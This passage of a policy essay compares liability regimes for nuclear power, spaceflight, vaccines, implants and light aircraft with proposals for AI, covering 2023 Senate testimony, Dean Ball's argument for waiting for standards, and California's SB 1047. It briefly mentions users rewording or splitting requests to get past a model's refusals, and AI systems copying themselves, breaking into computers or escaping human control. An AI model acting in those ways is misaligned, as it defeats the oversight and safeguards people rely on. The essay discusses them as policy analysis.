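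Congress kept the cap even after the risk was better understood. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the NRC advised Congress in 2021 to renew the scheme for only ten years, mainly because companies were about to build new types of reactor. In 2024 Congress renewed it for forty years, to the end of 2065. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complained in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that neither chamber had held a hearing to explain the extension. The 1957 cap of $560 million, equivalent to about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, including small modular reactors that hardly anyone imagined when Congress set it.

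No American accident has been large enough to draw on the upper layers. The plant's insurance covered all of the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims would be paid sooner and more surely than through ordinary lawsuits. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on how large the next accident is.

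Two proposals would apply parts of this scheme to AI. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering developers a liability cap in return for thorough safety documentation certified by a federal body. They also cite the rule that a nuclear operator remains responsible for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate, as a precedent for misuse of AI. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's for catastrophic AI risk, as that risk becomes better understood. He would have the understanding come before the insurance, but Congress set up the nuclear scheme before it had a credible estimate of how likely an accident was.

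A different obstacle to transferring the scheme to AI would be identifying whom to charge. The United States has 95 large power reactors, each at a known address with a licence that the government can withdraw. A stolen or freely published AI model can run on computers whose owners never joined an industry pool. The premium would also have to be large enough to matter while remaining collectable. Nuclear operators can pay theirs because a power station earns money for decades, and even so the law spreads the payments over several years.

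### Space launch: insurance based on maximum probable loss

In 1988 Congress set up a system to pay for harm that rocket launches cause to people not involved in them. The launch company buys insurance up to the "maximum probable loss", which officials estimate for each licence, but never has to buy more than $500 million of this cover. The government undertakes to pay claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, adjusted for inflation, provided Congress votes the money.

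The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now runs the system, defines maximum probable loss for people and property unconnected with the launch as the largest loss with at least a one in 10 million chance of happening. If analysts estimate that a rocket has exactly that chance of doing at least $80 million of damage, and a smaller chance of doing more, the company must insure for $80 million. A rocket launched over open sea will usually need less insurance than one that passes over a town.

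The estimates behind this were crude for a long time. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the FAA was still valuing each possible casualty at $3 million, the figure it had used since 1988. Companies could still buy insurance and launch rockets. An error in the estimate shifted some of the cost between the company's insurer and the government, but the injured person could claim either way, at least up to the second limit.

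Ball lists SpaceX launches among the technologies that developed under a liability "waiver". That word is misleading for people on the ground, who keep their right to sue and whose claims the company must insure against. Federal rules require the launch company, its contractors and its passengers, who have agreed to fly, to waive claims against one another.

An equivalent estimate would be harder to make for AI. Analysts can calculate where the pieces of a rocket might land and how many people live there, but they have no comparable way to estimate the harm from a model that strangers may use to attack a power grid or a hospital. Insurance based on a poor estimate, with the government or an industry pool covering losses above its limit, may still serve victims better than waiting for a good estimate.

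### The learning period for passenger spaceflight

In 2004 Congress also had to decide how to regulate passenger safety on private spacecraft. SpaceShipOne, a private craft, had just carried a pilot to space, and companies expected to sell seats soon. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explains that Congress did not want to stifle the new business and preferred to wait until enough flights had shown what rules were needed. Congress therefore barred the FAA for eight years from proposing most rules for the safety of people on board, and required companies to tell passengers in writing that the government had not certified the craft. This reasoning closely matches the argument for delaying AI liability until evaluation standards exist, but it applied to rules enforced before any harm occurs, not to claims by injured bystanders.

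After 2004, American companies carried no private citizens to space until 2018. When the original eight-year period ended in 2012, the FAA had hardly anything to learn from, so the first extension, to 2015, was consistent with the purpose of the law. Congress then moved the date to 2023, passed several short extensions, and in May 2024 set the date at 1 January 2025. Industry wanted a longer extension, and SpaceNews reported that bills before Congress that year would have added five years or postponed the rules until October 2031. In December 2024, Congress moved the date to 1 January 2028.

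By then, commercial human spaceflight had a safety record to learn from. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 licensed or permitted missions up to May 2025, more since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. No passenger had died, but on one of the 36 suborbital flights, a 2014 test, a Virgin Galactic vehicle broke up, killing a crew member. The law let the FAA make rules after such a fatal accident, but the agency made none, and the board that investigated the crash did not recommend any.

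A 2015 law required reports to Congress on whether standards were maturing while regulators waited. Two years later the FAA published a list of indicators that industry and government were ready, including agreed safety standards and a voluntary system for reporting mishaps. In April 2023 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed the evidence for the FAA, as Congress had required. It found the FAA's indicators too vague to measure progress, with no targets to show when the industry was ready. It did not find that the ban on rules had helped to produce standards, and it recommended letting the ban expire.

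The FAA took a similar view in September 2023. It said voluntary standards were less advanced than it had expected, and that the absence of rules may have been part of the reason. A company has little reason to spend engineers' time on a standard nobody will require it to meet, and it may give away a trade secret by sharing what went wrong on a flight. Both RAND and the FAA thought officials and industry could write rules and standards at the same time, using each to inform the other.

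The industry's advisers to the FAA disagreed, because missions were still rare, few companies flew them, and the craft differed so much that a rule suited to one might be useless for another. A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the technology before it became as safe as it could be. The advisers thought the industry would be ready for rules only when flights were routine, which "could take decades", and they wanted to wait until then. Their position is coherent, but it changes the promise Congress made in 2004, which was to wait until there had been enough flights to see what rules were needed.

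I would not treat 51 missions as proof that passengers were safe without rules, since one fatal accident in 36 suborbital flights is a rate of nearly 3 per cent. Some craft also flew under a safety standard, which NASA wrote because it needed one as a large customer. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to the space station to show by calculation that the risk of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270.

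The 2004 law shows how a promise to wait can go wrong. It set a date but did not require anyone to produce the standards by then, and each extension reduced the pressure to do so. When Congress moved the date to 2028, it did not ask for further reports on readiness. A similar pause for AI liability would need named tests, a body responsible for writing them, and a default that applies if the work is late. Even then, people harmed by misuse of a model are more like the family under the flight path than the passenger, because they did not sign a form accepting the risk.

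### Vaccines: compensation while causation was disputed

Vaccine makers faced a rise in lawsuits in the early 1980s, mostly from parents who believed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had damaged their children's brains. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that families had filed nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 and were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

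The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund, now financed by a tax on each dose. An injured person must apply to it before suing the manufacturer, but does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or anyone careless. If an injury appears within the time listed for it in a table kept by officials, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Someone who rejects the award can still sue, but on narrower grounds, and since *Bruesewitz* cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective. In return for the protection, Congress required doctors and manufacturers to report suspected injuries and ordered scientific reviews of the injuries vaccines could cause.

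In 1986 scientists did not know how often, if ever, the whooping cough vaccine caused lasting brain damage. Families did not have to prove that the vaccine was the cause if their child had a listed injury that appeared within a set time, but other families did. As evidence accumulated, officials narrowed the list, and in 1995 they stopped presuming that the vaccine had caused lasting seizure disorders. Compensation had begun before this evidence was available, at a modest cost per dose. The steamboat law of 1838 had also made uncertainty count against the defence, but with vaccines the whole industry's customers shared the cost of compensation.

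Vaccine makers also had to satisfy regulators before selling their vaccines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on being able to identify the product, observe the tests and know roughly which harms to look for. Liver damage is a familiar danger of new drugs, and researchers have established ways to measure it. The FDA developed its requirements alongside those methods rather than waiting for a finished science of drug testing. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the same system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, people can develop it unobserved, and nobody can list most of the harms it might cause. These are good reasons not to copy drug approval, and also reasons to hesitate before copying the vaccine fund, which relies on doctors recognising a short list of injuries.

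### Implant suppliers: what liability did to innovation

The clearest evidence that liability can damage innovation comes from suppliers of materials for medical implants. Vitek, a small firm in Texas, made jaw implants coated with a material that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. DuPont won, but the cases took about ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants were increasing at the same time. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the sales were tiny compared with the possible legal bills.

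Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The law lets suppliers of raw materials and parts have cases against them dismissed early if they neither made nor sold the implant and delivered what the contract specified. Patients still have a claim against the manufacturer, which designed the implant and could test it.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo estimated the effect of the suppliers' fear of lawsuits by comparing American patents for medical implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Their method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Implant patenting fell by about 36 per cent relative to the other devices. Patenting in the polymers did not fall significantly, probably because implants were such a small part of the polymer business.

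A fall of that size is a serious loss, and some patients probably went without better implants. But patent counts are an imperfect measure of useful invention. Some inventors may also have moved from implants to other devices, which would widen the gap between the two without reducing invention overall. The study measures what happened when suppliers faced lawsuits from a market in which they had almost nothing to gain. A large AI developer earns its revenue from its models and cannot leave the market so easily. The finding applies better to a university group that publishes a small model for free, or a firm that contributes one dataset to someone else's system. It supports protecting such suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence for protecting the company that trains and sells the frontier model.

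Earlier work on manufacturers in general found more mixed results. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), matched insurance data on product liability with research spending by large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more product research at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

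The study undermines the claim that any liability must slow innovation, but it compared firms with one another, so the cause could run partly the other way. A company that keeps inventing things may attract more claims because its products are new. Higher research spending also doesn't show that the research made anybody safer. For AI, the important unknown is which part of the curve a developer is on. Ordinary injury claims against a company with billions in revenue may encourage safety research, while the damages from a single catastrophe could exceed everything it owns. The early 1980s data contain no losses of that kind.

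Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) also linked less liability to less invention. Medical device patenting fell after some American states limited what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals, with the largest effects in fields where doctors faced the most claims. Doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, and limits on their liability weaken that demand. If businesses that use AI models are liable for the results, they may similarly pay more for models with better safeguards.

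### Light aircraft: whether protection made flying less safe

American manufacturers delivered 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, some over aircraft that had been flying for decades. High fuel prices and a large stock of used aircraft also hurt sales. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of August 1994 barred most claims against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making light piston aircraft in 1986, then resumed production.

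In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident fell once an aircraft turned 18 and its maker could no longer be sued. If the threat of lawsuits kept old aircraft safe, accidents should have risen at that point. Pilots and owners also behaved more cautiously. The economists suggest that people take more care when they can't expect a manufacturer to compensate them.

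This result challenges the assumption that more liability always means fewer accidents. But it concerns aircraft that left the factory 18 years earlier, when the maker could no longer change most of the design and the pilot could still decide whether to fly in bad weather or replace a worn part. The study can't show how a manufacturer would design its next aircraft if nobody could sue over it. Someone whose bank account is emptied by a criminal using an AI model doesn't have the kind of control over the risk that a pilot has. A business that deploys a model has some, so the aircraft result is more relevant to that business's claims against the developer.

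Congress made a similar distinction in the 1994 Act. The 18-year limit does not apply to people who were outside the aircraft when it crashed, so a family whose house it hits can still sue the manufacturer. Nor does it protect a manufacturer that concealed a relevant defect from the FAA. The protection also begins only after an aircraft has been in service for 18 years, when its faults are mostly known. Delaying liability until evaluation standards exist would protect AI developers when their models' faults are least known.

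## The case for measuring first, 2023 to early 2024

Dario Amodei, in his Senate testimony of July 2023, and Dean Ball, in an essay of early 2024, both thought the science of testing AI models was immature. Amodei wanted Congress to make testing compulsory anyway, while Ball wanted legislators to wait until standards existed. Neither asked for a law to stop injured people from suing under existing rules.

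### Mandatory tests from an immature science

Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that models at the time could fill in some of the steps that textbooks and Google do not cover, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

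Amodei therefore wanted duties in place before the science was ready. Developers would have to test new models at regular points during training and again before release, and could not sell a model that failed. They would also have to meet strict cybersecurity standards to prevent theft of their models. Amodei accepted that such rules might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. On that timetable, a standards process lasting several years could finish after the danger had arrived.

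Public money for measurement was meant to make these tests worth requiring. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all the regulatory machinery would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risk. This is the best argument for measuring first, but it applies mainly to enforcement before harm occurs, which Amodei was asking for. A pre-release test that misses dangerous models gives false comfort. The argument is weaker for lawsuits, which start from harm that has already happened.

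Amodei also answered the objection that early tests would be poor. He asked the senators to imagine looking at big flying machines a few years after the invention of flight, with little idea which would crash. He said rules should change as people learn more about crashes, though he did not know the best way to write such rules. He expected tests to pass a model that turned out to be unsafe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, so he supported a power to recall models. A recall prevents further harm if the developer still controls the model, but it does not compensate people already hurt, and Amodei did not say who should. By 2026 he was calling for mandatory audits.

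Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the same hearing and was even more doubtful about measurement. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) conceded that nobody could yet write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threatened human existence. But he thought developers should bear the consequences of that ignorance. He pointed out that providers in aviation and medicine have to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, and said, "If that's not possible, so be it."

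Until better criteria existed, Russell would have banned specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping with biological weapons or defaming real people. A system that did any of these would be taken off the market, and its provider might pay a fine. Officials can enforce such a rule without estimating probabilities, because seeing the behaviour once is enough. But the rule may be far too strict. Chatbots in 2023 sometimes invented accusations against real people, so a literal ban on defamation could have removed all of them from sale. Russell told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was "no excuse".

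### Liability at the hearing and in the senators' framework

Amodei did not discuss liability in his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the other two witnesses did. Yoshua Bengio said regulation and liability would "help a lot" against AI systems that escape human control. Russell compared a developer to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said that if a customer buys several pounds and builds a bomb, the company bears some of the liability, even if the packet carried a warning.

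Everyone knows that enriched uranium is dangerous, so that seller could hardly claim to be surprised. With immature evaluations, it is unclear whether a given model is more like uranium or more like a chemistry textbook, which also helps a few readers do harm. Russell's comparison works for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous, but it assumes the danger of a model that nobody knows how to test.

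Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, also wanted to let individuals sue. He argued that agencies often come under the influence of the industries they regulate, and that private lawsuits are a check on that influence. He asked the witnesses to support the idea and remarked that he saw "nodding heads". The transcript does not identify who was nodding, so the remark is weak evidence that Amodei supported the idea.

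In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a federal AI law. According to Blumenthal's office, companies building sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body, and the licence would require them to test models before deployment and report incidents. Both that body and private plaintiffs could take a company to court when its models "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". The framework also called on Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms, does not cover AI.

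Ball read this as liability for any harm a model caused, however careful its developer had been. The text allows that reading but does not require it. A cognizable harm is one that a court can recognise as grounds for a claim, and the framework never specifies whether the plaintiff must also prove carelessness. Ball was right that the senators had not specified the hardest part. But they could have done so by choosing between negligence and strict liability, and that choice does not depend on progress in testing models.

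In the next Congress, the two senators introduced a narrower bill on the use of personal data and creative works to train AI. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, Senator Hawley's office quotes Blumenthal as wanting companies "liable legally" for using personal information without consent. A court can decide whether a company had consent without measuring what its model can do.

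### Ball's sequence: research, standards, law

Ball set out the fullest version of the argument for waiting in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought legislators had the order backwards, because they were planning to punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone had defined what it means for a model to work properly. In his preferred order, researchers and industry first learn how models behave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then turns that knowledge into nonbinding standards. Finally, a legislature passes a short law requiring anyone who sells a model in a particular industry to follow the relevant standard.

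A law like that would be pre-harm enforcement, so Ball's sequence ends in regulation and does not settle who should compensate victims. The sequence could also take a long time. President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST 270 days to produce standards for evaluating models. Ball doubted that satisfactory standards would be ready by then and thought they might take years to finalise.

To show what a mature standard looks like, Ball quoted the federal test for brake fade, the loss of stopping power as brakes heat up. A vehicle of 10,000 pounds or less must make five stops from 60 miles an hour (88 feet per second), slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second. At that rate, it stops in about six seconds and 260 feet. It must then make five more stops at the highest rate it can reach between 5 and 15. A second test requires ten stops in the first set instead of five. The rule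 also limits pedal force to between 10 and 60 pounds in the check stops that set the baseline. With this much detail specified, two testers with the same car should get the same result.

Ball contended that nobody could yet write an equivalent for AI models, because people knew too little about how the models were used, how they failed and how they worked inside. His argument was strong for misuse. If a regulator required a model to refuse 100 listed requests for help with a nerve agent, a developer could train it to refuse those 100, but a determined user could still reword the request or split it into harmless-looking questions. Brake tests don't have this problem, because drivers don't look for ways to make their brakes fail. Amodei had made a related point at the hearing when he said that the results of biological tests had depended on using world experts, so a test that looked reliable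 could later turn out not to be.

But Ball also asked for more knowledge than the brake rule requires. He wrote that defining reasonable care for AI developers would need major advances in interpretability (the study of why models behave as they do) and alignment (making them behave as intended). The brake test measures only how the car stops, not the chemistry of the brake pads. Standards can also describe what a company does instead of what its product does, such as who may copy a model's weights and whether anyone checks the access records. Amodei mentioned in his written testimony that Anthropic had already shared its views on good cybersecurity practice with the government and other developers. A standard against theft was therefore closer to being ready in 2023 than one against misuse.

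Ball's car analogy also gets the history wrong. He wrote that the manufacturer may be liable if a well-maintained car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian, and that this system makes sense because federal standards define a safe car. But drivers had been able to sue manufacturers since *MacPherson* in 1916, half a century before those standards existed.

The history supports a narrower version of his claim. Courts began to accept claims about a car's crash design, as in *Larsen*, only around the time the first federal standards took effect. A claim that a developer should have made its model harder to misuse is closer to the claim in *Larsen* than to the one about a broken wheel in *MacPherson*.

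Ball's essay argued for delaying general laws written by a legislature, not for suspending ordinary lawsuits. He expected both judges and official standards to shape liability for AI developers. Courts, he wrote, apply existing law to the facts of each case, work slowly, and respond to harms that someone has at least plausibly demonstrated. In 2025 he proposed a safe harbour.

The debate in these months included five reasons for waiting: fair notice, the limits of courts, the danger of bad early rules, the unfairness of blaming developers for what users do, and harm to open research. These reasons do not all count against the same kinds of liability.

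### Fair notice of what the law requires

A developer that wants to obey the law needs to know what the law demands. This is a strong argument against enforcing a vague duty before any harm occurs, because the state would be punishing a company that had hurt no one for missing a standard nobody had described. It is also a fair objection to a new statute that leaves its central term undefined. It is a weak argument against ordinary negligence law, which has never specified every precaution in advance. Under strict liability, a developer knows that it must pay for the harm it causes, although it still can't tell how much it will owe.

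Waiting also leaves companies uncertain. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported in March 2024 on comments it had received about AI accountability. Google DeepMind wanted policymakers to clarify who, from researchers to end users, is liable for misuse. A trade association for information managers said fear of liability had kept companies from using software that analyzes photographs of car crashes. Congress could settle some of these questions before evaluations improve, including how developers and their customers should share the cost of an injury. The need for fair notice is a reason to legislate early on those points.

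### Whether courts can judge care

Judges and juries may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one if experts can't agree on what care requires. This is a serious objection to negligence claims over untried safeguards. It applies whether the right to sue comes from a new statute or from existing tort law, so it is broader than Ball's own conclusion. The objection is much weaker where the missing safeguard was as cheap and proven as the tugboats' radios, and it has no force against strict liability or a duty to publish a safety plan.

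Plaintiffs have a more basic problem getting information. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA that people harmed by an automated decision may not know that a company used AI at all, let alone how the system worked. Twenty-three state and territory attorneys general asked for disclosure of the key elements of high-risk systems. Requiring disclosure before any harm occurs would give courts better evidence later. If courts lack the facts to judge whether a company took enough care, a legislature can require companies to disclose them. Companies have little reason to disclose them voluntarily while everyone waits for standards.

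### Early rules that fix poor practice in place

An early rule can force companies to keep running a bad test, much as the 1838 steamboat law made crews follow a safety-valve rule that may have done harm. Amodei warned the Senate Judiciary Committee against relying on static requirements and asked for a process that could replace a test once people found it inadequate. Bengio wanted an agency because nobody could predict what rules the country would need in two or three years.

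Their concern is strongest against a detailed statute, which takes another vote to change. It is weaker against an agency that can revise its rules. Russell told the senators that, as he recalled, nuclear designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, then once in a million, and later once in ten million. That requirement became stricter as engineers learned more, though the early history of nuclear risk estimates is a reason not to take the figures at face value. The concern hardly applies to negligence, because a court asks what was reasonable at the time, and the next court may expect more.

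### Developers blamed for what users do

In Ball's most intuitive examples, someone defames a neighbour in a message that an iPhone's AI autocorrect helped to type, or uses ChatGPT to write a pitch for a Ponzi scheme without telling it about the fraud. Making Apple or OpenAI pay would be unreasonable, and Ball feared that a badly written law would allow it. His examples are good arguments against a statute that makes developers pay whenever a model played some part in a harm. But courts do not need better evaluations to see that the user is to blame. Under ordinary tort law, they can already reject claims against the developer because it did nothing careless or contributed too little to the harm. The examples also do not support a company's objection to testing its models before release.

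In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*, Castro, a vice president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposed placing liability on operators, the businesses that deploy AI systems, instead of on the developers of the underlying models. He reasoned that a developer can't foresee everything that will be built on its model, from customer service to health care, whereas an operator knows its own application. He also accepted that liability gives businesses a reason to make safer products, so long as it falls on whoever can control the risk.

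Castro's reasoning suits a clinic that installs a chatbot without checking its medical answers. It fits less well when the developer runs the chatbot itself, because the developer is then also the operator. Under it, the victims of a thief who runs a stolen model would get no compensation unless they could find the thief and he could pay. Better evaluations will not change any of this, so Castro's view is a reason to limit developers' liability permanently, not to postpone it until standards exist.

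Anthropic told NTIA that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" could hinder progress. That objection applies only to an extreme rule and would still allow developers to share liability. Some other commenters wanted responsibility assigned according to each party's ability to prevent the harm. Under that test, a developer might be responsible for weak safeguards in the model, and an operator for connecting it to hospital records without supervision.

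### Open release and research

Ball's sequence starts with research, and he feared that early laws would damage it by making developers afraid to publish their models. Outside scientists can study a published model directly, and NIST needs what they learn. In the same issue of Hyperdimensional, he reported that the Arc Institute, a research centre, had released Evo and made it free for anyone to use. Evo is trained on DNA and can predict whole genomes of simple organisms.

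Publishing a model also means giving up control of it. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a company running its own model can watch how people use it, change it, or cut off a user who abuses it, but that none of this is possible once others hold a copy. He thought the open models released by July 2023 posed limited risks, but worried about much larger ones to come. Without that control, an open developer could not meet a duty to shut down a misused model, and strict liability could make a university group pay for what strangers did with its model. Such a group might stop publishing, as the implant suppliers stopped selling.

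The harm to open research is a good reason to exempt small and non-commercial releases from new statutes and from some rules that apply before any harm occurs, but it does not justify suspending negligence law for a large company that publishes a model it found dangerous in its own tests. The company can't withdraw the model once it is published, so it should take more care than it would with a release it could withdraw.

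Ball wanted the government to pay for computing power so that more scientists could study AI. Public money may not be enough. Russell cited an estimate that, in the first three months of 2023, eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop human-level AI, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. He thought the threat of a forced recall would move some of the companies' own money into safety, because a company would need to understand its product to show that the fault would not recur, and could not put the product back on the market until it did. The threat would also give companies a reason to hide failures. Russell told the senators that a recall system would first need a duty to report incidents, and Amodei agreed that such a duty would not hold back innovation.

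## California's SB 1047, 2024: the argument applied to a bill

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It contained duties like those Amodei had asked Congress for a year earlier, including safety tests before release and protection against theft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents in Congress called the bill premature because nobody had standard tests for dangerous capabilities. That objection applied most strongly to the version before the legislature in early August. Amendments later that month addressed much of it, but the final text still banned the release of any model with an "unreasonable risk", and courts would have struggled to apply that ban without better tests.

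### What the bill required of developers

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. A company that trained such a model further (fine-tuning) would count as the developer of a new model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

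The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something seriously criminal with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Harm from a model's information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere. This exception roughly puts the idea of uplift into law, because it excludes harm from information that people could already get without the model.

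The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut it down and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out how the company would test for critical harm and what safeguards it would use, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. No recognised body had issued a standard, so each company would have written its own checkable specification. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests so that others could repeat them. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026.

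The rules on theft depended less on the science of evaluation. Developers had to have "reasonable" protection against unauthorised access, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and it had to suit the model's risks. They also had to report any theft of the weights to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. A court could judge most of this as it would judge a bank's security, by asking who had access and whether anyone was monitoring it.

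Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety duties. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and did not change their existing rights. A first violation could cost the developer up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask for damages, including punitive damages, and for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

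The $500 million figure was part of the definition of the harm that developers had to prevent, not a minimum for penalties. A developer could have owed a penalty if its violation injured one person or damaged some property. The penalty clause also included violations that cause "theft or misappropriation of property", without specifying whose property. A company whose poor security let a thief copy its weights might therefore have owed a penalty before the thief used them, although a court could have read the phrase to mean only other people's property.

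### Whether liability required actual harm

Commentators disagreed about when the Attorney General could act. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers would face no civil penalties without harm or an imminent risk, but a court could order them to deal with an unreasonable risk beforehand. An article on the website of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after an event.

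The bill's text supports the Future of Life Institute on the main point. Penalties for breaking the safety duties applied only if the violation involved death, injury, property damage, theft, or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The clause on injunctions had no such condition. If the Attorney General learned that a company was about to release a covered model without testing it, he could have asked a court to order the tests. He could not have collected a penalty unless the release created an imminent danger.

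The institute slightly overstated how much the bill protected developers, who could also be penalized for silencing or punishing whistleblowers, even if no one had been hurt. The *Los Angeles Times* made the bill sound narrower than it was. The shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled, but their duty to install safeguards also covered copies controlled by others.

SB 1047 therefore combined a duty to pay, which mostly depended on harm, with a power to intervene before harm. The exception was the phrase "imminent risk", under which a developer could have had to pay before any harm occurred. The argument about measurement is strongest here, because a court would have had to judge how dangerous a model was with no accident to examine.

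### What the August amendments changed

The bill had been harsher in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised the June version for state legislators. In mid-August, Wiener accepted amendments that changed the bill's central duty. Calvin explained the change on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

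| | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Provide "reasonable assurance" that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Tests | Identify specific tests before training | Describe a testing procedure before training, and record the specific tests before release |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, with no harm needed | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for training, if there is harm or an imminent risk |
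| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models |
| Outside audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |

The "reasonable assurance" requirement applied to the model. A company could have tested for a year, hired the best outside experts and still not known whether it had provided enough assurance, because tests do not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), complained that developers would have to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, with a certainty "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". That criticism was fair at the time. The August amendments also removed the perjury clause.

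"Reasonable care" is a standard for the developer's conduct. To judge it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. A court could have assessed them without an agreed test of what a model can do. For example, it could have seen that a developer skipped tests it had promised to run, or that its three main rivals all checked for something it ignored.

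The change was less complete than Calvin suggested when he wrote that the new term replaced the old one throughout. A separate clause, which did not mention care, still prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On a literal reading, a developer could have investigated the risk properly, reached an honest but mistaken conclusion, and still broken the law. Courts might have softened the clause by reading it together with the duty of care, but the legislature could have written that connection into the bill.

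### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats on 7 August, before the amendments, Zoe Lofgren wrote that the bill required companies "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. "Adhere" was too strong a word for the bill as passed, which required developers to "consider" such guidance. A company could have read a recommendation, decided that it did not suit its model, and done something else. The wording was probably no stronger in the version she criticised, because Anthropic's letter of 23 July also quoted it as "consider", though about guidance from state agencies.

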